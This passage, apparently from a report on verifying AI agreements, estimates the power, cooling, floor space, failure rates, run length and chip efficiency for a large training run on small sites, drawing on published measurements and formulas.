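Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured how capping chip power affected speed in 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s, close relatives of the H100 with the same 700-watt rating. They set caps between 200 and 700 watts and divided the percentage of chip power saved by the percentage of speed lost. The median ratio was 1.27 for ordinary (dense) models and 1.43 for the pretraining of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A 10 percent loss of speed therefore saved 13 to 14 percent of chip power, as a rough average over the range of caps. A smaller set of runs on H100s gave similar ratios.

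The cap saves little or no power overall if the run must still finish on the original date. A developer who accepts a 10 percent slowdown needs 11 percent more servers to meet that date, and the cap doesn't reduce the power used by their fans, memory and processors. With the Brookhaven split of 5.6 kilowatts for the chips and just under 3 kilowatts for everything else, total power would rise by about 2 percent for a dense model and stay about the same for a mixture-of-experts model.

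Mild power caps do better. Ardestani and colleagues used simulations to choose a cap for the GB200, whose power limit can be set as high as 1,200 watts. They project that a cap of 1,000 watts cuts chip power by 16.7 percent and speed by only 5 percent, while 900 watts cuts power by 25 percent and speed by 12 percent. Meta planned for 960 watts. At that setting, a rack needs 12 percent less power than at the maximum, and each chip is about 4 percent slower. The saved power can run extra chips, so the site as a whole does about 11 percent more work. A developer who wanted only the original amount of work could do it with about 10 percent less power. Meta raised the cap to 1,020 watts after measurements on the running hardware showed some power to spare.

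Capping may work best for reinforcement learning, which involves generating text. On the H200, a cap slows the arithmetic units but hardly affects the memory, so jobs that spend much of their time waiting for memory, such as text generation, lose less speed. Colangelo and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but among the jobs they did test, those that used memory most heavily generally tolerated caps best. For pretraining, a developer can probably expect a saving of at most about a tenth without finishing later.

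### Racks, halls and yards

A cluster's floor area depends mainly on how much heat the operator can remove from each rack. Meta's air-cooled design has 16 H100s per rack, while Brookhaven fits 40 by mounting a water-cooled heat exchanger on each rack as a rear door. At the assumed 0.2 square metres per chip, each Meta rack needs 3.2 square metres. This is about six times a rack's own cross-section, which Epoch AI puts at half a square metre, and the rest is for aisles and equipment between the rows. The table uses 3.2 square metres for every rack.

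| Design | Chips per rack | Power per rack | Hall area per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, air-cooled (Meta) | 16 | 17.7 kW | 180 m² |
| H100, water-cooled doors (Brookhaven) | 40 | 51 kW (rated) | 63 m² |
| GB200, liquid-cooled in an air-cooled building (Meta) | 36 | 49.6 kW | 190 m² |
| GB200, Nvidia's 72-chip rack | 72 | Over 100 kW | Under 32 m² |

Meta's GB200 figure looks out of place because the racks are in an older building with no water supply for cooling them. Liquid carries the heat from the chips to two neighbouring cooling racks, which release it into the air of the hall. Each computing rack therefore takes up three rack positions, and despite the liquid cooling, the hall's power per square metre is about the same as it would be with air-cooled H100s.

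The land needed outside the data halls is much harder to reduce. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene occupies 3.5 square kilometres for a planned 1.2 GW, or about 2,900 square metres per megawatt. That is about 16 times the area per megawatt of an air-cooled hall and about 90 times that of the densest design in the table. Much of the site must be roads, spare ground and space for its own gas-fired power plant, so the ratio is a poor guide to what a developer short of land would need.

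Even so, some of the outdoor equipment is unavoidable. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 210 air-cooled chillers and a large substation at the 300 MW building in Texas. Plans for a data center that will serve Anthropic list 238 emergency diesel generators. Packing the chips more tightly doesn't shrink this equipment, because a megawatt of computing needs the same transformers and releases the same heat whether it fills 180 square metres or 30. As racks become denser, the equipment yards therefore take up a growing share of the site.

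### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled server, fans push air across the chips, and the room's cooling system must cool the hot air that comes out. At Brookhaven, this air passes through the rear door, where water at 15.5 °C absorbs the heat and keeps the room at about 24 °C. Direct liquid cooling usually transfers the heat to the building's water without first releasing it into the air.

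A site of 1 MW would hold about 710 H100s in 45 of Meta's air-cooled racks, or in 18 racks with Brookhaven's doors. Large fans and air conditioners can cool Meta's racks, much as they do in an ordinary data center. Brookhaven's doors need chilled water, but one chiller the size of those in the Texas building would be enough, since that building has one for every 1.4 MW of computing equipment.

At 10 MW, the site has about 7,100 chips and needs six or seven such chillers, placed in a row beside the building or on its roof. It could instead use evaporative cooling towers, which take up less space but consume water. At 100 MW, the site would need more than 60 chillers and would probably have its own substation. Meta's buildings hold about 30 MW of computing equipment each, so an operator with similar designs would need three or four buildings. These chiller counts are scaled down from one very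 large building in a hot climate, and the operator of a small site would want at least one spare.

### The reference run over one year

These measurements do not change the estimate that a one-year run needs about 40,000 H100s, which assumes 40 percent utilisation. The power supply for them could be as small as 49 MW if each server has the same peak draw as the Brookhaven one, the network adds 6 percent and the PUE is 1.1. It would be 72 MW with Meta's allowances for supporting servers and reserve and the capacity ratio of 1.3 from Epoch's inventory, or 61 MW with Meta's cooling allowance in place of that ratio. The 55 MW in the calculation is reasonable for a lean, purpose-built site but a little low for a conventional one.

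If the servers on the lean site run at 76 percent of their rating, average draw would fall to about 45 MW. The run would then use about 390 GWh instead of 490, which accounts for more than half of the difference between 490 GWh and Epoch's 310 GWh for Grok 4.

The racks would take up 3,200 to 7,900 square metres, not counting those for the network and supporting servers, and 30 to 40 large chillers would have to stand outside. A developer that stayed at 10 MW would need five to seven years to finish the run, assuming the same range of power per chip.

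## How long runs have lasted, and how long they could

At 10 MW, the reference run would take five to seven years, far longer than any published run. Large runs usually finish within a few months, and the slowest documented ones took less than a year. Developers keep runs short mostly for commercial reasons, which may not apply to a developer whose main concern is a small footprint.

### Records of past runs

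Epoch AI has estimates of training time for 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2018, splits the growth in training compute into longer training (1.53-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and faster chips (1.41-fold). On a logarithmic scale, longer training accounts for a third of that growth. Its share is closer to a fifth if training time grew 1.4-fold a year and compute grew fivefold, as they have since 2020. Developers have used the longer runs to train with more compute, and their clusters have kept growing.

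The first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, took 12 hours to train on eight chips in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Llama 3.1 took about two months on 16,000 chips. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures reported by the publication Transformer. Epoch's chip-hour estimate for Grok 4 works out to about 100 days on 100,000 H100s.

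The longest run by a leading developer with published details is probably the one that trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. Only 180 days of that were training, and restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest. The run used about 6.7e22 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the reference run.

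About once every two weeks, the team also changed the network, the rewards or the version of the game, then continued training from the existing parameters. Its method, called surgery, produced a modified network that was as skilled as the old one. The team made one of these changes eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions. A long run doesn't have to keep its original design, although nobody has published a comparable series of changes to a large language model.

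A public project in Spain took longer with fewer chips than the leading developers use. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* reports that training ALIA-40B, a language model with 40 billion parameters, took more than eight months. The center's *ALIA 40b* lists between 1,024 and 2,048 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw less than 3 MW. Even if 2,048 chips had matched the H100 and run at 40 percent utilisation for eight months, they would have completed only about 3 percent of the reference run.

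*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), written while ALIA-40B was still training, estimated that the run would take 215 days in total. The supercomputer was new, which made faulty chips more likely, and once it opened to other users, each restart had to wait in a queue. The run seems to have been long because hardware was scarce rather than because anyone planned to keep the cluster small, but it is still the closest published precedent for a slow run on a modest site.

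### Failures and worn-out chips

If chips fail at a steady rate, as the calculation assumed, the reference run has about the same number of failures however long it takes. Records from real clusters allow a rough test of that assumption.

Llama 3.1 405B is the best documented case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of its pretraining on 16,384 H100s, during which the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without much human help.

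Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives a rate of one unexpected interruption per 2,100 chip-days from these figures. The same calculation works for smaller clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects reports from the training of two open models, BLOOM and OPT, and from the Acme research cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training another open model on 480 chips.

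| Run or cluster | Chips | Reported interruptions | Chip-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 chip failures a week | 1,300 to 2,700 |
| K2 | 480 | Hardware trouble almost every week | About 3,400 |
| OPT | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | Under 350 |
| Acme | Over 1,000 | One every 1 to 2 days | Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 2,100 |

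Failure rates per chip-day vary tenfold, but not consistently with cluster size. Llama 3.1 used 43 times as many chips as BLOOM and had about the same rate. The rates also cover different kinds of failure. BLOOM's includes only chip failures, while OPT's includes any hardware or infrastructure problem that stopped the job.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) provides better evidence, using 11 months of records from two Meta clusters. Jobs on eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures (about 380 chip-days), and jobs on 1,024 chips for 7.9 hours (about 340 chip-days). For jobs on more than about 32 chips, the time between failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of chips, as the steady-rate assumption implies.

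The failure rate was much less steady over time. On one cluster it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, as engineers fixed a driver bug, added a new health check and dealt with a few bad network links. A run of several years would probably go through many such episodes, so its total number of failures could differ from the estimate by a large factor in either direction.

At Llama 3.1's rate, the reference run's 14.5 million chip-days would bring about 6,900 unexpected interruptions. The 145,000 chips of the 100-day version would stop every 21 minutes, and the 7,200 chips of the 10 MW version every seven hours. The slower run loses less time to them. Software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure the cluster has to repeat the work done since the last one. If saving takes time c, checkpoints are t apart and the cluster fails f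 times an hour, then:

share of time lost = c ÷ t + f × t ÷ 2

Saving checkpoints more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The loss is smallest, at √(2cf), when t = √(2c ÷ f). Since f is proportional to the number of chips, this minimum grows with the square root of that number. Epoch calculates a loss of 2.1 percent for Llama 3.1, with a 2.5-second save every four minutes. If saves were equally quick, 145,000 chips would lose about 6 percent and 7,200 chips would lose 1.4 percent.

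Restarts also take time. Epoch roughly estimates that each one took five minutes for Llama 3.1. At that length, restarts would use about a fifth of the larger cluster's time and 1 percent of the smaller one's. Epoch describes a faster method for huge clusters, which keeps spare copies of the model in the memory of other chips, but the 10 MW cluster would hardly need it. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance achieved 97 percent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips, a cluster not much bigger than the 10 MW one.

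Wear is harder to assess. The blogger Goedecke traced a common claim, that heavily used AI chips last three years at most, to a single anonymous quotation. Llama 3.1's records are better evidence, though they cover only 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions. If all of those chips were beyond repair, which is probably too pessimistic, Meta was losing about 6 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, a four-year run would have to replace roughly a quarter of its chips. K2's team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use, and a similar reserve would cover about a year of such losses. The rate could rise as chips age, and Meta's cluster was too new, and its records too short, to rule that out.

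### The best run length under a deadline

If chips can run for years, developers must have other reasons to stop training after a few months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) offers an economic reason. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline who buys all the chips on the day the run starts. By starting later, the developer can buy better chips but has less time to use them.

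Suppose that chip performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, which means that it multiplies by e^g every year. A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T gets:

compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

Here H₀ is the performance per dollar of today's chips. A short delay improves the chips at the rate g and uses up the remaining time at the rate 1 ÷ (T − S). The developer should wait as long as the first rate is greater, and start when the two are equal:

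best run length = T − S = 1 ÷ g

If chips improve by a third a year and a developer has ten years left, waiting a year shortens the running time by a tenth but makes the chips a third faster, so the developer should wait. With one year left, waiting six months halves the running time and makes the chips only about 15 percent faster.

Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona had worked this out in 1999 in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months, which makes the best length for a run 26 months. A calculation that would take 41 months on a computer bought today would finish three months sooner if the researchers waited a year to buy one.

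For AI chips, Sevilla and colleagues used an annual growth rate of 0.281, or a doubling every two and a half years. Considering hardware cost alone, the best run length is therefore 3.55 years. Better algorithms shorten it, because they assumed that a developer chooses a training method at the start and keeps it. They added a rate of 0.541 for algorithms, based on a measured 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. The combined rate of 0.822 gives a best run length of 1.22 years, or about 15 months. They considered 15 months an overestimate, partly because the 44-fold gain came from image recognition and language models seemed to be improving faster.

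Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of algorithmic progress to threefold a year and put hardware progress at 1.35-fold, which lowers the limit to 8.6 months.

| Improvements counted | Rate g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 estimate | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms, 2022 estimate | 0.822 | 15 months |
| Chips and growing budgets, 2022 estimate | 1.31 | 9 months |
| Chips, algorithms and growing budgets, 2022 estimate | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
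| Chips and algorithms, updated estimate | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Growing budgets shorten the run only if the developer has to buy every chip at the start. A developer who can add chips during the run has no reason to wait for a larger budget before starting, so with hardware progress alone the maximum run length is again 3.55 years. In May 2026 Epoch published a version of the analysis that also includes algorithmic progress and lets the developer add chips, and its maximum is 10.2 months.

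The updated limit has a wide confidence interval, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Uncertainty about hardware progress matters less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) says that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and using that figure instead of 1.35 lowers the limit only to 8.0 months.

If training times keep growing 1.4-fold a year, frontier runs should reach the limit around May 2027. According to Epoch, compute growth might then slow, or developers might add chips faster to compensate, which would make frontier sites even larger. At 8.6 months, the reference run needs about 55,000 H100s and 77 MW, so a competitive developer who followed the model would still need far more than 10 MW.

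### How the model fits past runs

In 2023 a student working with Epoch's researchers tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted 4,320 hours, which matches the 180 days of OpenAI Five. It exceeded the strictest limit at the time, 5.4 months, which counted chips, algorithms and budgets together, but stayed within all the others.

The reasoning behind the limits fit the data much less well. The average run used a chip two and a half years old, with about half the performance per dollar of the best available, whereas developers who traded running time for better chips would mostly buy recent ones. That trade would also mean that, within any year, longer runs tended to use poorer hardware, but they did not, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs to compare. Longer runs also got far more compute per dollar of hardware, so many developers could have saved money by training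 for longer. The pattern was the same among the larger runs.

Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open AI models, said they didn't plan around future chips because hardware improves in jumps that are hard to foresee. A new generation arrives only every year or two, so postponing a run by a month usually gains nothing. The model also counts the full price of the chips against one run, even though the owner can reuse them, which makes buying many chips for a short run look more wasteful than it is.

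The student was more than 95 percent confident that the model does not describe how developers chose their run lengths, but thought its upper limits plausible. Extending the trend in each year's longest run gave a rough forecast of 6.6 months for the longest run in 2030. ALIA-40B's training run has already exceeded that, though the model was well behind the frontier. The nine-month figure is best read as a rough guide to when a long run becomes a poor investment, because there is only weak evidence that anyone plans by it.

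### Why nine months is not a physical limit

Epoch AI says the practical reason runs rarely exceed six months is that nobody wants to release a model that is already out of date. Apart from the memory limit, it sees no fundamental obstacle to training for longer. The physical limits it identifies apply to runs that do too much computation in too little time. With 2024 technology, a three-month run larger than about 2e28 FLOP would need so many chips that they would spend much of their time moving data.

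*Simulations* (2012) describes the choice between starting and waiting for a faster computer as a race between research groups. If the calculation takes the group that starts first longer than 2.17 years, that group still finishes, but later than one that waits. This is the same 26-month threshold that the Arizona astronomers found.

Sevilla and colleagues' formula also shows how far behind a slow run would fall. A run of length L gets g × L × e^(1 − g × L) times as much effective compute (FLOP weighted by the quality of the algorithms) as a run of the best length that costs the same and ends on the same day. With the updated rates, a one-year run gets 94 percent as much, a two-year run 46 percent, and a four-year run 6 percent.

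A company that sells access to its models could hardly accept a result 18 times smaller than a rival's, but the comparison doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to complete 5e26 FLOP. The penalty may also be smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that a run keeps its original chips and methods to the end. The OpenAI Five team, for example, changed its methods more than twenty times.

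### Minimising power instead of cost

The same reasoning, with energy efficiency in place of performance per dollar, can find the lowest peak power at which a developer could finish the reference run within a given time. None of the works above covers that goal, so the results here are this report's own calculations. If energy efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year, a rate drawn from chip data, then g is 0.47 and the best run length is 1 ÷ g, or about 2.1 years.

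Suppose the deadline is four years away and the developer waits 1.9 years to buy chips, which are by then 2.4 times as efficient as today's. The cluster has 2.1 years left instead of four, so it has to work 1.9 times as fast. At that efficiency, it needs 78 percent of the power that today's chips would draw running for all four years, a saving of only 22 percent.

Replacing the chips during the run saves much more, because the early years still contribute. If the developer always had the newest chips and held the power constant, the total compute would be:

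compute = power × today's energy efficiency × (e^(g × T) − 1) ÷ g

Over four years this comes to almost three times the computation that today's chips would do on the same power, so the run needs only about a third as much power. Nobody could replace chips continually, but replacing them all a few times gets most of the benefit. The table's megawatt figures start from H100s, which would draw 14 MW for a four-year run. The last column assumes that AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

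| Plan for a four-year deadline | Power at 1.6× a year | Starting from H100s | Power at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips throughout | 100% | 14 MW | 100% |
| Wait, then run until the deadline | 78% | 11 MW | 95% |
| Start now and replace all chips once | 54% | 7.5 MW | 67% |
| Start now and replace all chips every year | 43% | 6 MW | 56% |
| Continual replacement | 34% | 4.7 MW | 47% |

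At the slower rate of improvement, waiting gains almost nothing, but replacing the chips once still saves a third. The best time to replace them is a little after the halfway point of the run. At either rate, a four-year run that began on H100s would need less than 10 MW with one replacement.

Replacing chips costs money and takes some engineering. The yearly plan requires four full sets of chips, and a secretive developer would have to hide every purchase. Moving the model to a new cluster should be manageable, because software already saves checkpoints in case of failure, and in principle the new cluster can resume from one. People associated with EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the details.

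Waiting for better chips saves more power when the deadline is longer. If chip efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, each extra year of waiting divides the power needed by 1.6, while each extra year of running the same chips saves less than the one before. With six years available, a developer who waited almost four years and trained for the remaining two would need about 4 MW, compared with about 9 MW for running H100s for all six years. With only two years available, waiting would raise the power needed, because the best run length is longer than two years.

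### If an agreement slows progress

International limits on AI could slow the improvement of chips or algorithms, which would raise the economic limit on run length. The next table applies the updated rates to several cases, where "half speed" means half the value of g. The last column compares a four-year run with the best run that costs the same and ends on the same day.

| Progress under the agreement | Best run length | Effective compute of a four-year run |
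|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms as now | 8.6 months | 6% |
| Chips stop improving | 11 months | 15% |
| Algorithms at half speed | 14 months | 31% |
| Both at half speed | 17 months | 46% |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.3 years | 98% |

Algorithmic progress matters much more than chip progress because it is estimated to be much faster. If algorithms stopped improving, a four-year run would lose almost no competitiveness. If chips stopped improving too, the model would give no limit on run length. An agreement that slowed AI research would therefore remove much of the commercial pressure against long runs with a small footprint, so inspectors could not assume that a cheating developer would finish within nine months.

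A slowdown would also reduce the power that developer could save by waiting. Someone who wants a given level of capability, rather than a given FLOP count, can save a great deal of power by waiting for better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year and energy efficiency 1.6-fold, the lowest-power plan for a four-year deadline is to wait about 3.4 years and train for less than eight months. The run would then need only about 1.2e25 FLOP and less than half a megawatt, with efficiency gains again counted from H100s. That result depends on threefold progress continuing for more than three years and on the developer learning of the new methods, so it is far more speculative than the figures for a fixed compute budget. If an agreement stopped algorithmic progress, the same capability would still take 5e26 FLOP. If it also stopped chips from improving, neither waiting nor replacing chips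 would save any power, and a four-year run on H100s would need the full 14 MW.

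## How far more efficient chips lower the power

Replacing H100s partway through a run saves power because newer chips do more arithmetic per joule. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and has already brought out two generations since, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Rubin chips, a one-year version of the reference run would draw about 12 MW instead of 55. Part of that saving comes from better hardware and part from using numbers with fewer bits, a reduction that any developer can make only once or twice.

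### Number formats and advertised speeds

Most recent AI chips, like the H100, do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit on the same power. Comparing a new chip's 8-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed therefore overstates the gain from better engineering by a factor of two.

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that the peak performance per watt of Google's TPU chips rose 29-fold between the v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025. The v2 had no 8-bit mode, so that figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the v2 with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is just under 15-fold.

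The latest step, from the TPU v5p to Ironwood, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. On paper, performance per watt rose 5.6-fold, or 2.8-fold in 16-bit. Google's figure for carbon emissions per useful operation, which depends on the electricity the chips actually use, fell by a factor of about 3.7. Real workloads gained more than the 16-bit figure but much less than the advertised 5.6-fold.

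Headline speeds may also be based on sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Sparsity doubles the nominal speed, but training rarely uses it, so all the speeds below are for ordinary, dense arithmetic.

Large training runs have probably moved to 8-bit number formats by now, although leading developers seldom disclose which formats they use. In August 2025, EPRI wrote that most recent models had trained in 16-bit, but it expected a switch soon because DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit. By March 2026, gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic*, a blog post that relays data from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, called 8-bit the dominant training format. That claim is second-hand, but it fits the trend toward shorter formats that Epoch AI describes in its database of more than 180 AI chips. Even an 8-bit run keeps some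 quantities, such as the running totals of its gradients, in longer formats.

Four-bit training is less established. In 2025 Nvidia reported pretraining a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. That training run took about 7e23 FLOP by the usual rule, or about 1/700 of the reference run's compute. The estimates below don't rely on four-bit training.

### Efficiency chip by chip

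A facility gets much less useful work from each joule than a chip's specification suggests. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's 16-bit efficiency as 1.4e12 FLOP per joule. At 40 percent utilisation, and counting the energy used by the site's other equipment, the facility gets a little under 3e11 useful FLOP per joule, about a fifth of the specification.

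The table applies the same corrections to other chips. It keeps 40 percent utilisation for 16-bit calculations but uses 30 percent for 8-bit, since a chip that calculates faster is more likely to be waiting for data. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit therefore multiplies useful speed by 1.5 instead of 2.

| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit / 8-bit (FLOP/s) | Facility power per chip | Useful FLOP per joule, 16-bit | Useful FLOP per joule, 8-bit |
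|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 3.1e14 / none | 0.88 kW | 1.4e11 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, per H100-equivalent | 1e15 / not used here | 2.3 kW | 1.7e11 | – |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1e15 / 2e15 | 1.4 kW | 2.9e11 | 4.3e11 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2.5e15 / 5e15 | 2.0 kW | 5.0e11 | 7.4e11 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2.3e15 / 4.6e15 | 1.4 kW | 6.6e11 | 1.0e12 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (2026) | – | – | – | 1.4e12 |

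The power figures vary in quality. For the A100, EPRI puts the GPT-4 cluster at 22 megawatts, which is 0.88 kilowatts per chip across 25,000 chips. For the GB200, Epoch AI gives 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, and the table adds 10% for cooling and electrical losses.

Google's paper gives Ironwood's power only relative to earlier chips. Epoch cites a measured average of 2,176 watts for a server with four v5p chips and assumes a peak 1.3 times as high, which is about 0.7 kilowatts per chip. Google's ratios imply that an Ironwood is rated at 1.8 times the power of a v5p, or about 1.3 kilowatts, and 1.4 with cooling. By this rough estimate, an Ironwood draws about as much power as an H100 and does more than twice the work.

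Published estimates of the efficiency gain from the H100 to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, range from about 50 to 75 percent. They differ mainly because Nvidia sells the chip with several power limits. EPRI compares the H100 with a B200 rated at 1,000 watts and finds a gain of about 60 percent. gu-log gives 47 percent, which matches a GB200 at its maximum of 1,200 watts. The table's gain is higher, at 74 percent, because a 72-chip rack uses a smaller share of its power for fans, processors and other parts than an eight-chip server does.

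The Rubin figure is the least certain. It applies gu-log's 83 percent gain over Blackwell to the whole rack, although that gain is for the chip alone. The gain is also for 8-bit arithmetic only and could be much smaller in 16-bit.

### The reference run on each chip

A run of 5e26 FLOP, divided by these efficiencies, gives the energy it needs, and the run length then gives the power.

| Chip and format | Energy | Power for 100 days | Power for one year | Time needed at 10 MW |
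|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 980 GWh | 410 MW | 112 MW | 11 years |
| Ascend, 16-bit | 800 GWh | 330 MW | 92 MW | 9.2 years |
| H100, 16-bit | 490 GWh | 200 MW | 55 MW | 5.5 years |
| H100, 8-bit | 320 GWh | 135 MW | 37 MW | 3.7 years |
| GB200, 16-bit | 280 GWh | 117 MW | 32 MW | 3.2 years |
| Ironwood, 16-bit | 210 GWh | 87 MW | 24 MW | 2.4 years |
| GB200, 8-bit | 190 GWh | 78 MW | 21 MW | 2.1 years |
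| Ironwood, 8-bit | 140 GWh | 58 MW | 16 MW | 1.6 years |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 100 GWh | 43 MW | 12 MW | 1.2 years |

At 10 MW, the run takes 14 months on Rubin chips, only a few months longer than Epoch's economic limit of about nine or ten months. A run of 1e26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would need only 8.5 MW to finish in 100 days on the same chips.

Google's emissions data provide a check on the Ironwood rows. If Ironwood performs 3.7 times as many useful FLOP per joule as a v5p working in 16-bit at 40 percent utilisation, a one-year run would draw about 18 MW, which is between the table's 24 MW for 16-bit and 16 MW for 8-bit.

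Epoch's sketch of a future 10 GW cluster provides a check for the GB200. The cluster has a peak 8-bit speed of 2e22 FLOP/s and runs at 30 percent utilisation, so it would finish the reference run in 23 hours and use about 230 GWh. Spread over longer periods, the same energy comes to 96 MW for 100 days, 26 MW for a year, or 10 MW for 2.6 years. But Epoch rounded the speed up, and the combined peak of its 51,000 racks is closer to 1.8e22 FLOP/s, which raises the energy to about 250 GWh and the one-year power to 29 MW.

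That is still 35 percent more than the 21 MW in the table, although both use the same chip, format and utilisation. Epoch AI adds 10 percent for network and other equipment and uses a PUE of 1.35, while the table has no separate network allowance and uses a PUE of 1.1. In a count of the world's AI power use, Epoch AI makes a larger allowance, multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, which would put the one-year run at about 32 MW. A purpose-built site with little overhead might need only 21 MW, while a conventional one would need around 30 MW.

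Floor space shrinks faster than power because each new generation of chips also fits more computing into a rack. The one-year run needs about 40,000 H100s in 16-bit but 10,600 GB200s in 8-bit, which fit in 147 racks. At 3.2 square metres per rack, the GB200s would take up 470 square metres, a little more than a basketball court, compared with 7,900 for the air-cooled H100s.

The chipmaker AMD expects this to continue. It projects that two of its racks in 2030 will match 570 racks from 2024 while using a twentieth of the electricity, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. That would cut the number of racks by a factor of 285 but the heat by a factor of only 20, so each rack would draw about 14 times as much power. If AMD is right, the machines for a run like this could fit in an ordinary room, but the chillers would still need a yard outside.

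### Developers with older or less efficient chips

A developer who can't buy the newest chips needs more power for the same run. On A100s, the one-year run draws twice as much as on H100s and nearly ten times as much as on Rubin chips. Newkirk and colleagues cite a test in which training BERT, a small language model, used 146 kilowatt-hours on a server with four A100s and 368 on one with four RTX 8000s, an even older Nvidia chip.

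Chinese developers are the most important current case, because American export controls restrict their access to leading chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese-made chips, the best known of which are Huawei's Ascend series, are beginning to power training runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses the Ascend 910B and 910C. The site has 170 MW of computing equipment and is as fast as about 81,000 H100s, so it needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with 1.3 kilowatts per H100 in an H100 server.

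These estimates are based partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment and may not be very exact. Epoch projects that by early 2028 the site will have 351 MW for 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 kW each. That is more power per H100-equivalent than today, which would be odd for an expansion unless Huawei fills it with its older chips or builds in a lot of spare capacity.

The gap could also be wider than the table shows, because it uses the same 40 percent utilisation for Ascend and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. At 30 percent utilisation, the one-year run on Ascend chips would draw 122 MW.

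The extra electricity that inefficient chips use costs little compared with the site itself. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms a GB200 rack by using four times the power, and that electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, the reference run's electricity would cost about $45 million on Ascend chips and $10 million on GB200s in 8-bit. The difference is about 0.5% of the Horinger site's capital cost, which Epoch puts at $6.4 billion. The extra power matters much more to a developer trying to stay hidden, because the site has to release more than four times as much heat.

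Huawei may not close the gap soon. According to Epoch AI, it is limited to 5 to 7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, and its main hope of catching up, its first chip with stacked layers of logic, won't arrive until 2030. A country that relies on Huawei's chips would therefore find it harder to conceal a large undeclared run than a country that can buy from Nvidia or build its own TPUs.

### The yearly trend

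Estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency improves range from 1.26-fold to about 1.65-fold a year. They differ mostly in which chips they count and whether they include gains from switching to lower-precision number formats. The last column shows how long each rate would take to cut the power of a one-year reference run from 55 MW to 10 MW.

| Basis | Yearly improvement | Time from 55 MW to 10 MW |
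|---|---|---|
| 47 chips used for AI, 2010 to 2023 | 1.26-fold | 7.4 years |
| EPRI's lower assumption | 1.33-fold | 6.0 years |
| Nine widely used AI chips; Google's TPUs in 16-bit | 1.40-fold | 5.1 years |
| EPRI's higher assumption, with a move to 8-bit | 1.52-fold | 4.1 years |
| Upper end of the range for the nine chips | 1.6-fold | 3.6 years |
| AMD's target for 2024 to 2030 | 1.65-fold | 3.4 years |

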